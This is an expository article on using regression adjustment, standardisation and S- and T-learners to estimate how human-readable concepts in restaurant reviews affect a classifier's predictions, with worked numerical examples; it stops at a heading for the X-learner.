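# Regression adjustment and meta-learners for estimating concept effects on model predictions

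## What a concept effect is and when regression can recover it

A concept effect is the change in a machine-learning model's output if one human-readable property of the input were different and everything else stayed the same. Suppose a classifier reads restaurant reviews and scores how positive each one is from 0 to 1. Its users may want to know how much the score depends on what the reviewer wrote about the food, and how much on the service or the noise. Food, service and noise are concepts, which are properties that a reader can recognise in a text and label with a few values, such as positive, negative or unknown. The classifier is the explained model. The methods below treat it as a function f that anyone can query with a text to get a score or a list of class probabilities.

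Researchers can estimate a concept's effect by editing the text, by hand or with a language model, and querying the explained model again. They can also look for a real text that has the other concept value but matches the original on every other label. A third method is to fit a regression that predicts the model's output from the concept labels and use it to estimate the effect. Regression requires only the labels and outputs, not new text or access to the model's weights, but it rests on several assumptions, one of which is very hard to check.

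### The average and the individual effect

The average version of the effect got its name and definition from Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, who wanted to explain image classifiers. For a concept C and two of its values, c and c′, the average concept effect is

```
E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]
```

where X is the input and E averages over the population of inputs. The do-operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. Writing do(C = c′) means that someone intervenes in the process that produces the inputs and sets the concept to c′. The ordinary condition C = c′ only picks out the inputs that happen to have that value. Reviews that happen to praise the food also tend to praise the waiter, so the two averages can lie far apart.

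An effect is defined for a change from one value of a concept to another. The effect of changing food from negative to positive is therefore defined separately from the effect of changing it from negative to unknown, which means the review no longer judges the food. If f returns a list of class probabilities, the effect is also a list, with one number per class.

For a single input there is the individual concept effect, which Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, defined alongside a dataset of restaurant reviews and their edited versions. Take a review x that came out of circumstances u, meaning one diner's evening at one restaurant. Its individual effect is

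```
E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x)
```

The definition still needs an expectation because the same diner could have worded the changed review in many ways. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write its texts from recorded ingredients, so it can also hold the sources of the wording fixed, which reduces the expectation to the output for one particular text. The two definitions differ for an oddly worded review. Under the first, the odd wording affects f(x) but averages out of the other term, whereas under the second, the same writing habits affect both terms and may partly cancel.

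### The missing input

It may seem strange that anyone has to estimate these quantities, given that the explained model answers every query. The causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to what it affects, makes the difficulty visible:

```
state of the world U ──► concepts C1 … Ck ──► text X ──► output f(X)

▲
                         writing V ─────────────┘
```

A diner's evening at a restaurant (U) determines what their review expresses about food, service, ambiance and noise (the concepts). The concepts and the diner's way of writing (V) produce the text, and the text produces the model's output. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) suggest style, syntax and length as examples of V in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*.

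The investigator controls only the last arrow, from input to output. Goyal and colleagues drew it thick in their own graph because it is a known mechanism, whereas the step from concepts to input is a natural process that may be very complicated. In a drug trial, the missing quantity is an outcome, because we never observe how a patient who took the drug would have fared without it. When explaining a model, the missing quantity is the input, such as the review that the same diner would have written about the same evening if the food had been good. Given that input, a single query to the model would produce the outcome. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, describe this as a version of the fundamental problem of causal inference, which persists even though a neural network is deterministic and open to full inspection.

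People and language models can write approximations of the missing review, called counterfactual texts. Regression doesn't need these because it predicts the output for the missing review from the outputs for existing texts.

### A worked example

Suppose the classifier has scored 1,000 reviews, and annotators have labelled the food and the service in each as good or bad. The table gives the mean score for every combination, with the number of reviews in brackets.

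| | Bad food | Good food | Food effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad service | 0.05 (490) | 0.40 (10) | 0.35 |
| Good service | 0.30 (250) | 0.95 (250) | 0.65 |

Each combination of concept values is a cell, so this example has four. The concept under study is food. Service is the covariate, the other labelled property that the comparison should hold fixed.

The quickest estimate is the mean score of all good-food reviews minus the mean score of all bad-food reviews. The 260 good-food reviews average (10 × 0.40 + 250 × 0.95) / 260, or about 0.93. The 740 bad-food reviews average (490 × 0.05 + 250 × 0.30) / 740, or about 0.13. The difference between the unrounded means is about 0.79.

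That figure is larger than the food effect in either row of the table because the two groups also differ in service: 96% of the good-food reviews report good service, compared with 34% of the bad-food reviews. Comparing reviews within each row removes this difference. Good food raises the mean score by 0.35 under bad service and by 0.65 under good service. Each row contains half of all reviews, so the average concept effect is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.50.

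A slightly different calculation gives the same number, and it is the one that generalises. If we set food to good in all 1,000 reviews and leave service unchanged, the expected mean score is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.675. If we set food to bad in all of them, it is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.175. The difference is again 0.50.

The surplus of 0.29 in the raw comparison has two sources. The first is confounding in the usual sense. Even with bad food, the 260 good-food reviews would have scored 0.156 more on average than the 740 others, because their service was better. The second is that the rest of the raw difference, 0.638, is the food effect among good-food reviews only, nearly all of which are in the row where food matters most. Among bad-food reviews the effect is only 0.45. Even a perfectly adjusted food effect is therefore incomplete unless we state which population it averages over.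 From here on the population is all inputs, which gives 0.50.

Cases where the true effect is known show most clearly how badly association can mislead. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar left its prediction unchanged and the average concept effect of colour was zero. Yet TCAV, an explanation method that scores a concept by its direction in the network's internal representation, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. A raw difference in means would have done little better. With equally common classes and an accurate network, the average output differs by about 0.8 between green and red bars.

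### From cell means to an outcome model

The calculation behind the 0.50 is standardisation, a method much older than machine learning. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace the direct form to the actuary F. G. P. Neison. In January 1844 Neison objected to comparing the average age at death between English districts whose populations differed in age, and proposed working out what each district's figure would have been with the age structure of the metropolis. They also reprint an example from the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard in which adjusting for age alone is misleading. In one set of records, 341 Danish doctors died between 1815 and 1870. National death rates for men of the same ages predicted only 301 deaths, which makes medicine look like an unhealthy profession. But doctors lived disproportionately in towns,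 where death rates were higher, and separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside predicted 392 deaths, more than actually occurred.

Let Z stand for all the covariates together. The general formula for one concept value is

```
E[f(X) | do(C = c)] = Σ_z E[f(X) | C = c, Z = z] × P(Z = z)
```

We compute the mean output at concept value c for each setting of the covariates, then average those means, weighting each by how frequently its covariate setting occurs in the whole population. The average concept effect is this weighted average at c′ minus the weighted average at c.

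With two concepts of two values each, a table of cell means is enough, but tables grow quickly as variables are added. Keiding and Clayton quote heart disease researchers who complained in 1967 that ten variables at three levels each make 59,049 cells. A regression can replace the table. It predicts the explained model's output from the concept and the covariates, and in this role it is called the outcome model. James Robins gave the idea a causal basis in 1986, in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, for the harder case of workers exposed to a hazard for years. The resulting procedure is called g-computation. *Causal Inference and Survey Data in Paediatric Epidemiology* explains that, for a single exposure at one point in time, g-computation is the same as standardisation with the full sample as the standard population.

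To apply this procedure to an explained model, the analyst queries the model once on every input and fits the outcome model to the recorded outputs, with the concept labels as predictors. The fitted outcome model then predicts an output for every input twice, once with the concept set to c′ and once with it set to c, leaving the covariates unchanged. The estimated effect is the difference between the two average predictions. The procedure requires no new texts and no further queries to the explained model.

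### The conditions

The right-hand side of the formula uses only labels and outputs, so anyone can compute it. Whether it equals the left-hand side is another matter. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Miguel Hernán and Robins, gives a short proof. Write Y(c) for the output that an input would have led to with its concept set to c. Then

```
E[Y(c)] = Σ_z E[Y(c) | Z = z] × P(Z = z)
        = Σ_z E[Y(c) | C = c, Z = z] × P(Z = z)
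        = Σ_z E[f(X) | C = c, Z = z] × P(Z = z)
```

The first line is arithmetic and always holds. Moving to the second line requires that, among inputs with the same covariates, some have concept value c and those are representative of the rest. Moving to the third requires that "the concept set to c" means what the label c records in the data.

**All confounding concepts have labels.** In the example, this condition means that the ten bad-service reviews with good food would have averaged 0.05, like the other 490, if their food had been bad. But if most of the ten describe restaurants with beautiful rooms, the classifier rewards praise of the room, and nobody labelled ambiance, then part of the 0.35 is due to ambiance, and the table doesn't show this. *Causal Inference* calls it logically impossible to verify this condition from observational data, because verification would need the outputs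 that are missing.

The situation is somewhat better for models being explained than for patients. A model's output depends on the world only through the input, so the diner's income or the weather can confound the comparison only if they affect the text in a way the model reacts to. An investigator who doubts the condition can also have people write some of the missing reviews and query the model on them, which has no equivalent in medicine. Goyal and colleagues were still pessimistic about adjustment for images, because in most cases nobody can hope to list every factor that goes along with a concept in a photograph. That objection is weaker for short reviews that deal with a handful of topics, but it still applies, because angry diners may also write differently, and the writing V in the graph then depends on the evening U.

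**Overlap** requires every concept value to occur with positive probability at every covariate value in the population. The propensity is the probability that an input has a given concept value given its covariates. In the example, the propensity of good food is 250/500 = 0.5 under good service and 10/500 = 0.02 under bad service, so overlap barely holds. Without those ten reviews, the mean for good food with bad service would be undefined, and so would the standardised average. An outcome model would still give an estimate for the empty cell, but it would be based on the assumed shape of the regression instead of reviews in that cell.

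Unlike the condition on confounders, overlap can be checked directly, by counting the reviews in each cell. It needs to hold only in the population of interest, so someone who cares only about reviews with good service can report an effect of 0.65 and ignore the other row. Even when every cell contains some reviews, the estimate can be unreliable if one cell has very few. If the ten reviews had averaged 0.50 instead of 0.40, the estimated average effect would have risen from 0.50 to 0.55, because those ten stand in for the good-food versions of 500 reviews.

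A concept effect requires a well-defined change in the concept. Hernán and Robins give the example of a man who gains 20 kilograms in each of two otherwise identical universes, by exercising less in the first and by eating more in the second. He has a fatal heart attack only in the first, so "the effect of gaining 20 kilograms" has no single value even for him. "Bad food" is also vague because it covers both a bland soup and a case of food poisoning. Regression on the label mixes these versions in the proportions found in the data. The result is acceptable as a summary, but not as an estimate of the effect of food poisoning alone.

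The same textbook has an example that closely resembles the problem of explaining a model. In a study of whether obese applicants get fewer interviews, the treatment is obesity as the employer perceives it from the photograph, and the biology behind it may be irrelevant. A classifier likewise reacts to what the review expresses, regardless of what the food was actually like. However, the writer's intended meaning, the annotators' reading and the model's reading may differ. Annotators supply the labels, so regression on those labels estimates the effects of what humans perceive. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) has to assume that readers perceive the property the writer intended, which sarcasm would violate. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) separates causal graphs over real-world concepts from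 graphs over concepts as the language model perceives them, and works with the latter.

Finally, it must be possible to change the concept without changing others. Goyal and colleagues note that this can fail when concepts exclude each other. For example, if one label is "mentions only the food" and another is "mentions the service", a review with the first label can't gain the second without losing the first.

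### Confounders and mediators

So far, service has been a confounder. A well-run restaurant has good cooks and good waiters, so food and service are correlated, and service also affects the score directly. Adjusting for service removes a difference in scores that food did not cause.

Suppose instead that food affects how diners describe the service, because those who loved their meal forgive the waiter and call the service good. Service is then a mediator, meaning that it lies on the path by which food changes the text. If nothing else links food and service, the raw difference of 0.79 is the total effect of food, because better food would also lead diners to describe the service as better. The adjusted 0.50 is now the direct effect, which is the effect of food with service held fixed. More precisely, it is the average of 0.35 and 0.65 over the observed mix of service.

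Both explanations fit the same table, so regression cannot determine which is correct. Gat and colleagues therefore start from a causal graph that encodes the investigator's beliefs. They adjust for confounders but not for mediators or colliders (variables that both the concept and the outcome influence). An investigator who wants the direct effect also adjusts for the mediators.

Whether to estimate the direct or the total effect depends on the question. Toker and colleagues simulate a hiring task in which gender influences the hiring label only through mediators such as education and work experience. Testing whether a screening model reacts to gender itself requires holding these mediators fixed, but they must be allowed to change if the question is how the model would have treated the same people had they been of another gender. Toker and colleagues use the total effect as their reference: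 they set the concept, update the variables it affects in the causal graph, and then generate the new text. The human editors behind CEBaB changed one aspect of a review and tried to keep all else constant, which comes closer to a direct effect. A regression that adjusts for every label also holds the mediators fixed, so it will look better against CEBaB's reference effects than against those of Toker and colleagues, even if it fits equally well in both cases.

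Some variables are both confounders and mediators, as in the problem Robins originally studied. Workers who fall ill leave their jobs, which ends their exposure, and the exposure may have made them ill. In such data, the standard analysis can understate the harm whether or not it adjusts for leaving work. Robins reanalysed data on copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic and found higher mortality, from lung cancer and overall, that the standard methods had missed. For concepts in a text, the safest protection is to settle their causal order before choosing covariates.

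### Why the covariates are labels and not the text

Adjusting for the whole text would account for every unlabelled confounder, since the text contains everything the model reacts to. But this adjustment fails because the text also contains the concept. Gui and Veitch point out that once the full text is known, the propensity, meaning the probability that the text is polite or that it praises the food, is either 0 or 1, so overlap fails for every input.

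The failure is even starker when the outcome is a model's output f(X). Since f(X) depends only on the text X, a regression that has the full text among its predictors can reproduce every output without using the concept label, leaving nothing for the concept to explain. No review could express something different about the food while its whole text stayed the same.

So the covariates have to be coarser than the text. Labels for service, ambiance and noise capture much of what might confound a food comparison and still leave room for food to vary. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) describes a tradeoff between overlap and fidelity, meaning how well the covariates capture all the language other than the property under study. Finer descriptions improve fidelity but reduce overlap. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) cites a result that strict overlap breaks down as the number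 of covariate dimensions grows, and lists the consequences for text as an open problem. The learned summaries of text that Gui and Veitch propose are one attempt at a compromise. Labelled concepts are simpler, and a person can count the texts in each combination of labels.

### What differs within a cell

The explained model's output depends partly on features of the text that the labels don't record. Two reviews can both report bad food and bad service but score 0.02 and 0.20 because one writer is furious and the other polite. Residual variation is the part of the output that differs between inputs in the same cell. Because a deterministic model always gives the same text the same score, all of this variation comes from differences between texts, so it isn't noise in the usual sense.

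Residual variation mostly adds noise to an estimate of the average concept effect. If it is unrelated to the concept within a covariate group, it averages out, though less completely in a cell of ten reviews than in a cell of 490. If it is related to the concept within a group, it confounds the estimate.

The regression's estimate of an individual effect can be right on average for a cell and wrong for most of the reviews in it. The polite review that scored 0.20 is in a cell with mean 0.05, and the table puts the food effect at 0.35 for every review in that cell. If politeness adds the same 0.15 whatever the food was like, the good-food version would score 0.55 and the individual effect is 0.35. If politeness helps only in bad reviews, the good-food version would score 0.40, the average of its new cell, and the individual effect is 0.20. The regression cannot distinguish these cases because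 the labels are the same in both.

In Toker and colleagues' design, texts with the same concept labels can differ widely. Each simulated personal statement combines the concept values with a persona, which supplies background details about the applicant, and a template, which supplies the narrative structure. The hiring dataset has 990 personas and 1,235 templates, so each set of labels can have more than 1.2 million different texts. An outcome model fitted to the labels predicts the same output for all of them.

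## One outcome model or several: the S-learner and the T-learner

Standardisation needs a predicted output for every input at two concept values, but it doesn't specify how to build the outcome model that makes these predictions. The analyst can fit one regression to all inputs, with the concept as one predictor among others, or fit a separate regression for each concept value. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, call the first the S-learner, for "single", and the second the T-learner, for "two". Both are meta-learners, meaning procedures that work with any regression method, from least squares to random forests. Both approaches were in use before they had these names. Okasa (2022), in *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects*, traces them to marketing research published in 2002, and Hazlett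 and Shinkre (2024), in *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"*, note uses of the separate-regressions calculation in 1941 and 1956.

The choice between the S-learner and the T-learner may hardly matter when there is plenty of data. When Künzel and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that mailed voting records to Michigan households, with about 229,000 people and seven covariates, the two learners' effect estimates had a correlation of 0.99. In an experiment with 501 people and 26 covariates, the two learners' estimates differed on whether there was any effect. Annotated text is usually closer to the smaller experiment, because labels are expensive and some combinations of concepts are rare.

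### The two algorithms

Künzel and colleagues considered a treatment with two values and a single-number outcome. Their setup needs only a short extension to cover a model being explained. Suppose a classifier returns K class probabilities, food has the values negative, unknown and positive, and the covariates z are the labels for service, ambiance and noise.

The S-learner is g-computation with a single regression. Once the explained model's outputs are recorded, it has three steps:

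1. Turn the food label into two indicator variables, one for unknown and one for positive, with negative as the reference value. Do the same for each covariate.
2. Fit one outcome model m̂(c, z) with K outputs to all n inputs.
3. For every input, predict the output at food value c′ and at food value c, leaving z unchanged, and subtract.

The T-learner uses the same recorded outputs:

1. Sort the inputs into three groups by their food label.
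2. In each group, fit an outcome model with K outputs that uses only the covariates. This gives three models in spite of the name.
3. For every input, including those in the third group, predict with the model for c′ and with the model for c, and subtract.

In symbols:

```
S-learner:       τ̂(zᵢ) = m̂(c′, zᵢ) − m̂(c, zᵢ)
T-learner:       τ̂(zᵢ) = m̂_c′(zᵢ) − m̂_c(zᵢ)
Average effect:  (1/n) Σᵢ τ̂(zᵢ)
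```

Each τ̂ is a list of K numbers, one per class. With least squares, the K outputs amount to K regressions on the same predictors, and the predicted probabilities always sum to one, so the effects sum to zero. Neither sum is guaranteed if penalties or trees are tuned separately for each class. In both learners, the effect of changing food from negative to positive equals the effect of changing it from negative to unknown plus the effect of changing it from unknown to positive.

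A single S-learner can estimate the effects of all four concepts, because each is already a predictor in it. The T-learner has to split the data separately for each concept, which takes twelve models in total. A model fitted to data split by food can then predict a different output for the same cell than one fitted to data split by service.

Both learners estimate the same effect for all inputs with the same labels. Künzel and colleagues show why the mean effect among those inputs is still a sensible target for individual effects. The expected squared error for one input's effect is the variance of individual effects among inputs with the same labels, plus the expected squared difference between τ̂(z) and their mean. The choice of learner affects only the second term.

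For an input that already has value c, an analyst can also subtract the explained model's actual output, using m̂(c′, zᵢ) − f(xᵢ). For a concept with two values and unpenalised least squares, Hazlett and Shinkre show that the average effect stays the same, because the residuals average to zero within each group. Individual effects change. For the polite review that scored 0.20, the difference between predictions gives 0.35, and subtracting its actual score gives 0.20. The labels are consistent with both possibilities, so choosing between the formulas means guessing how politeness affects the score.

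### What an additive S-learner averages

The simplest S-learner is an additive model fitted by least squares:

```
score = a + b × (good food) + s × (good service)
```

Changing the food label changes the prediction by b for every review, so b is both the individual and the average effect. In the running example of 1,000 reviews, b is 0.63, while the average concept effect is 0.50.

A standard result about least squares, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, shows where the 0.63 comes from. We get the same b if we first predict the food label from the covariates and then use only what that prediction leaves over. Let D be 1 for good food and 0 for bad food, let p be the share of good food among reviews with the same service, and let Y be the explained model's output. Then

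```
b = Σᵢ Yᵢ (Dᵢ − pᵢ) / Σᵢ (Dᵢ − pᵢ)²
```

Under good service p is 0.5, so the leftover is 0.5 for good-food reviews and −0.5 for bad-food reviews. This row adds 250 × 0.5 × 0.95 − 250 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 81.25 to the numerator and 500 × 0.25 = 125 to the denominator. Under bad service p is 0.02, so the leftover is 0.98 for the ten good-food reviews and −0.02 for the other 490. This row adds 10 × 0.98 × 0.40 − 490 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 3.43 to the numerator and 9.8 to the denominator. The result is 84.68 / 134.8, or 0.63.

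The leftovers sum to zero within each row, so the row's general level of scores cancels and only its food effect remains. For covariate groups of size n_z with propensity p_z and effect τ_z, the coefficient is

```
b = Σ_z n_z p_z (1 − p_z) τ_z / Σ_z n_z p_z (1 − p_z)
```

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the food label within the group. The additive S-learner therefore computes a variance-weighted average of the cell effects, a result that economists usually credit to a 1998 paper by Joshua Angrist. Here the weights are 9.8 for the effect of 0.35 and 125 for the effect of 0.65, so bad-service reviews get 7% of the weight even though they make up half the population.

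The fitted scores also show this problem. The additive model predicts 0.67 for good food with bad service, where the ten reviews average 0.40. Its other three predictions are within about 0.01 of the cell means. Least squares leaves a large error in that cell because it has so few reviews, but standardisation then uses the wrong prediction for all 500 bad-service reviews.

Słoczyński (2018), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, rewrites the coefficient as a weighted average of the effect among inputs that have the concept value and the effect among those that don't. The smaller group's effect gets the larger weight. In the example, 26% of reviews have good food, and the effect among them gets about 95% of the weight. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, gives an example using job postings labeled by a language model. When 13% of the postings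 are for remote jobs, the pay effect for remote jobs gets 81% of the weight.

Economists disagree about whether this is a fault. Hazlett and Shinkre attribute the weights to a wrong model, because the regression leaves out the variation in effects, and they recommend including it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2021), in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, point out an advantage: if the residual variance is the same everywhere, no other weighted average of the group effects can be estimated more precisely. In the running example, under that condition, the standard error of the 0.63 is about half that of the 0.50. The added precision may justify the weighting for someone who only wants to know whether food matters. But the weighting is poorly suited to ranking concepts by importance, because the weights depend on how each concept is distributed. The coefficients for food and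 noise therefore average over different mixes of reviews, which alone can change their order.

The weighting formula also assumes that a linear regression on the covariates reproduces the propensities. This always holds when service is the only covariate, but it may not when service, ambiance and noise are entered additively, for example if good food is common only when service and ambiance are both good. Hazlett and Shinkre derive the general expression for the coefficient. When the assumption fails, an extra term remains because the groups' general levels of output no longer cancel, so the coefficient need not be a weighted average of cell effects.

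### Concepts with three or more values

Annotation schemes usually include "unknown", and a third value creates a further problem for additive models. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that the coefficient for one value can include the effects of the others. They call this contamination bias. In their example, two schools place pupils in small classes, in classes with a teaching aide or in ordinary classes. Small classes have no effect in either school, and the aide has an effect of 1 in one school and 0 in the other. The regression coefficient for small classes is nevertheless −0.47.

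The same proportions make a plausible set of reviews. Half of them report bad service and half good service, and the noise label is distributed as follows:

| | Noise unknown | Complaint about noise | Praise for quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad service | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Good service | 10% | 45% | 45% |

Suppose praise for quiet never changes the classifier's score. A complaint about noise lowers the score by 0.4 if the service was good, but has no effect if the service was bad, because the score is already near zero. An additive regression on service and the two noise indicators estimates the effect of praise for quiet as +0.19.

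To isolate praise, least squares in effect predicts the praise indicator from service and the complaint indicator, then uses the residuals. A review labelled as a complaint can't also be labelled as praise, so the right prediction for it is zero whether service is good or bad. An additive prediction has to subtract the same amount for a complaint in both cases, so it can't be zero in both. It is 0.20 for complaints with good service and −0.20 for complaints with bad service. Complaints with good service therefore get a negative weight in the praise coefficient, and because their scores are low, they push the coefficient up.

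In the general result, a value's coefficient is the sum of two terms. The first is a weighted average of that value's own effects across covariate groups, with weights that average one. The second is a weighted sum of the effects of every other value, with weights that average zero for each value. The second term is zero if each other value has the same effect in every covariate group, or if the concept's values are equally common in every group. It is small if the variation in effects is only weakly related to the variation in frequencies.

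The size of the bias depends on the data. In the published version of their paper, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2024) reanalysed nine applications and found significant contamination in two of three observational studies and in none of six randomised experiments. Concept labels in naturally written text resemble the observational studies, because how often each value of a concept occurs usually depends on the other concepts. Dropping all reviews with the third value and running the regression on the remaining two removes the contamination but keeps the variance weights. Letting the concept's effect vary with the covariates removes both, provided every group has enough data.

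### Probabilities and log-odds

An additive model for a probability can predict values below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by adding effects on the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)), and converting the sum back into a probability. *CausalNLP* (Maiya, 2021), a toolkit that applies S-, T- and X-learners to text, includes an S-learner that uses logistic regression.

A model that is additive in log-odds is not additive in probability. Suppose good food always adds 2.5 to the log-odds. A review that would have scored 0.05 then rises to 0.39, one at 0.30 rises to 0.84, and one at 0.90 rises to 0.99. The effects on the probability are 0.34, 0.54 and 0.09, even though the logistic model has no interactions. The coefficient of 2.5 therefore does not estimate the average concept effect. To estimate it, the analyst has to convert the predictions with and without good food into probabilities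 for each input, subtract them, and then average the differences.

Changing the scale helps only if the effects are more uniform on the new scale. In the running example, good food adds about 2.5 to the log-odds of the mean score under bad service and 3.8 under good service, so the interaction persists. A logistic S-learner without interactions estimates the two food effects as 0.58 and 0.63, and the average of 0.61 is hardly better than the 0.63 from least squares.

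An additive logistic model of the cell means can be wrong even for a classifier that computes its probabilities from log-odds scores, as many do. Even if concepts contribute additively to those scores, the cell means may not be additive in log-odds, because each mean averages probabilities over different texts and the conversion from scores to probabilities is nonlinear. Regressing the log-odds of each individual output avoids that averaging but estimates a different effect, in which a move from 0.999 to 0.9999 counts about as much as a move from 0.50 to 0.91.

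### Shrinkage towards zero and away from it

The calculations so far used regressions without penalties. Flexible regressions must be constrained, or they fit noise in the sample. Ridge regression penalises the squared size of the coefficients, and the lasso penalises their absolute size, which sets many of them to exactly zero. For regression trees, the constraint is a limit on how often they can split the data. These constraints are meant to improve predictions of the output, and a regression can predict the output well while barely using the concept under study.

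A ridge penalty of strength λ on the food coefficient alone changes the additive estimate in the running example from 84.68 / 134.8 to 84.68 / (134.8 + λ). At λ = 50, the estimate falls from 0.63 to 0.46. If the data held only the bad-service reviews, the same penalty would reduce the estimate from 3.43 / 9.8 = 0.35 to 3.43 / 59.8 = 0.06. The penalty therefore shrinks the estimated effect of a rare concept value far more than that of a common one.

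An S-learner built on trees can miss the treatment effect completely. *A Tutorial Introduction to Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Meta-learners* explains that a tree may never split on the treatment if the treatment predicts the outcome poorly, and its predictions at both treatment values are then identical. Künzel and colleagues found a similar problem when they reanalysed a 501-person experiment in which canvassers held ten-minute conversations intended to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The original analysis found an average effect of 0.22 on a tolerance scale, with a standard error of 0.072. An S-learner built on random forests gave a much lower average, and almost none of its individual estimates differed significantly from zero. The trees split mostly on the participants' earlier attitudes because these predicted their later attitudes so well.

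For an explained model, a weak concept such as noise can therefore appear to have no effect because food and service predict the output so much better. This is less likely to happen with strong concepts. In another example by Künzel and colleagues, the treatment strongly predicted the outcome, and 97.5% of the trees split on it first. After that split, each tree models the treated and untreated separately, as a T-learner does.

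Penalties can also inflate an effect. Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016), in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation*, studied regressions that penalise the covariates' coefficients but not the treatment's. When the penalty shrinks a confounder's coefficient, the treatment's coefficient absorbs part of the confounder's influence. In the running example, the unpenalised service coefficient is 0.27, and good service is 62 percentage points more common among good-food reviews than among the others. Halving the service coefficient therefore raises the food effect by 0.62 × 0.13, or about 0.08, from 0.63 to 0.71. An extremely strong penalty removes the service adjustment, and the estimate returns to the raw difference of 0.79.

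Hahn and colleagues call this regularisation-induced confounding. It can occur even if every confounder has a label and the linear model is correct. In their formula for a ridge penalty, the bias depends on the effects of all the covariates but not on the true effect of the treatment, so the analyst can't tell from the size of the estimate how much of it is bias. *Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) still treats the problem as a central difficulty for tree-based estimators.

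The choice of reference value also matters here, although it is harmless in unpenalised regression. *Stochastic Tree Ensembles for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects* (2022) reports that Bayesian estimates depend on which numbers encode the treated and untreated groups. A penalised S-learner for food similarly depends on the reference value, because the penalty pulls the other two values towards it. The estimated effect of changing food from negative to positive can therefore differ depending on whether the reference is unknown or negative, even with the same data.

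### When separate models equal one model with interactions

The T-learner always uses the concept because it splits the inputs by concept value before fitting. In the running example, its two models reproduce the four cell means, so it returns the correct average effect of 0.50.

An S-learner with the right terms gives exactly the same answer. Suppose we let each food value v have its own intercept and its own slopes within a single regression:

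```
m(c, z) = Σ_v 1[c = v] × (α_v + β_v · z)
```

The bracket 1[c = v] equals 1 if the food value is v and 0 otherwise. The model is an S-learner with interactions between food and every covariate. Its sum of squared errors splits into one sum per food value, and each sum contains only that value's own α and β. Minimising the total therefore minimises each sum separately, as the T-learner does. Hazlett and Shinkre prove the equivalence for two values and least squares without a penalty. They also show that the concept's coefficient in the interacted regression equals the average effect if the analyst first subtracts each covariate's mean. Averaging the differences between predictions gives the average effect without this subtraction.

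For linear models, the choice is therefore which interactions to include. A T-learner for food that fits an additive model in each group lets the food effect depend on service, ambiance and noise. It still assumes that service and ambiance contribute separately at a given food value. If the classifier's output changes sharply only when both are bad, this T-learner also has the wrong form. A saturated model avoids this assumption by fitting a separate mean for every combination of concept values.

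The equivalence no longer holds when the models are penalised. Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, warn that two separately penalised models can show an effect where there is none. Each model shrinks its coefficients towards zero by a different amount, especially if the groups differ in size, which moves the difference between the models away from zero.

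This error can be large with the running example's cell sizes. Suppose food has no effect, and the mean score is 0.20 with bad service and 0.50 with good service. We fit a T-learner with a ridge penalty of 20 on the service slope in each group. Among the 740 bad-food reviews, service varies a lot, so the slope shrinks only from 0.30 to 0.27. Only ten of the 260 good-food reviews report bad service, so the data contain little information about the slope, and it shrinks to 0.10. The good-food model then predicts 0.39 for bad service, while the bad-food model predicts 0.21. The penalty alone therefore makes the T-learner estimate a food effect of 0.18 under bad service and 0.10 on average.

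### Parameters and data

The price of flexibility is easiest to see by counting. Four concepts with three values each have 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 cells. An additive model needs an intercept and two slopes per concept, so eight slopes. A T-learner for food with additive models needs an intercept and six slopes for each of the three food values. With 1,755 labelled texts, the numbers for each output of the explained model are:

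| Outcome model | Free parameters | Texts per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Additive S-learner | 9 | 195 |
| Additive T-learner for one concept | 21 | 84 |
| S-learner with all pairwise interactions | 33 | 53 |
| Saturated model | 81 | 22 |

The cells average 22 texts each, but the texts are spread unevenly. Even if the four concepts were independent, a cell that combines four values each found in 10% of texts would hold 0.18 texts on average. Correlations between concepts make some cells even emptier. A saturated model gives no estimate for an empty cell, and an additive model's estimate can be as far off as the 0.67 predicted for a cell whose mean is 0.40.

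The T-learner fits a separate model for each concept value, so the models for rare values have the least data. If 2% of the 1,755 texts praise the quiet, the model for that value has 35 texts to estimate seven parameters. Some covariate value may be missing from those 35, and its slope then can't be estimated without a penalty. Errors in this model also affect the average effect, which uses the model's predictions for all 1,755 texts.

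Künzel and colleagues state the cost as a rate. If the squared error of each separate regression shrinks in proportion to its sample size raised to the power −a, the T-learner's squared error is of order

```
m^(−a) + n^(−a)
```

where m and n are the sizes of the two groups. The exponent a is 1 for a correctly specified linear model, so eight times the data cut the error to an eighth. For a function of one variable about which we know only that it has a limited steepness, a is 2/3, and eight times the data cut the error to a quarter. Whatever a is, the smaller group dominates the sum, and more texts with the common value can't make up for too few with the rare one.

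### The X-learner

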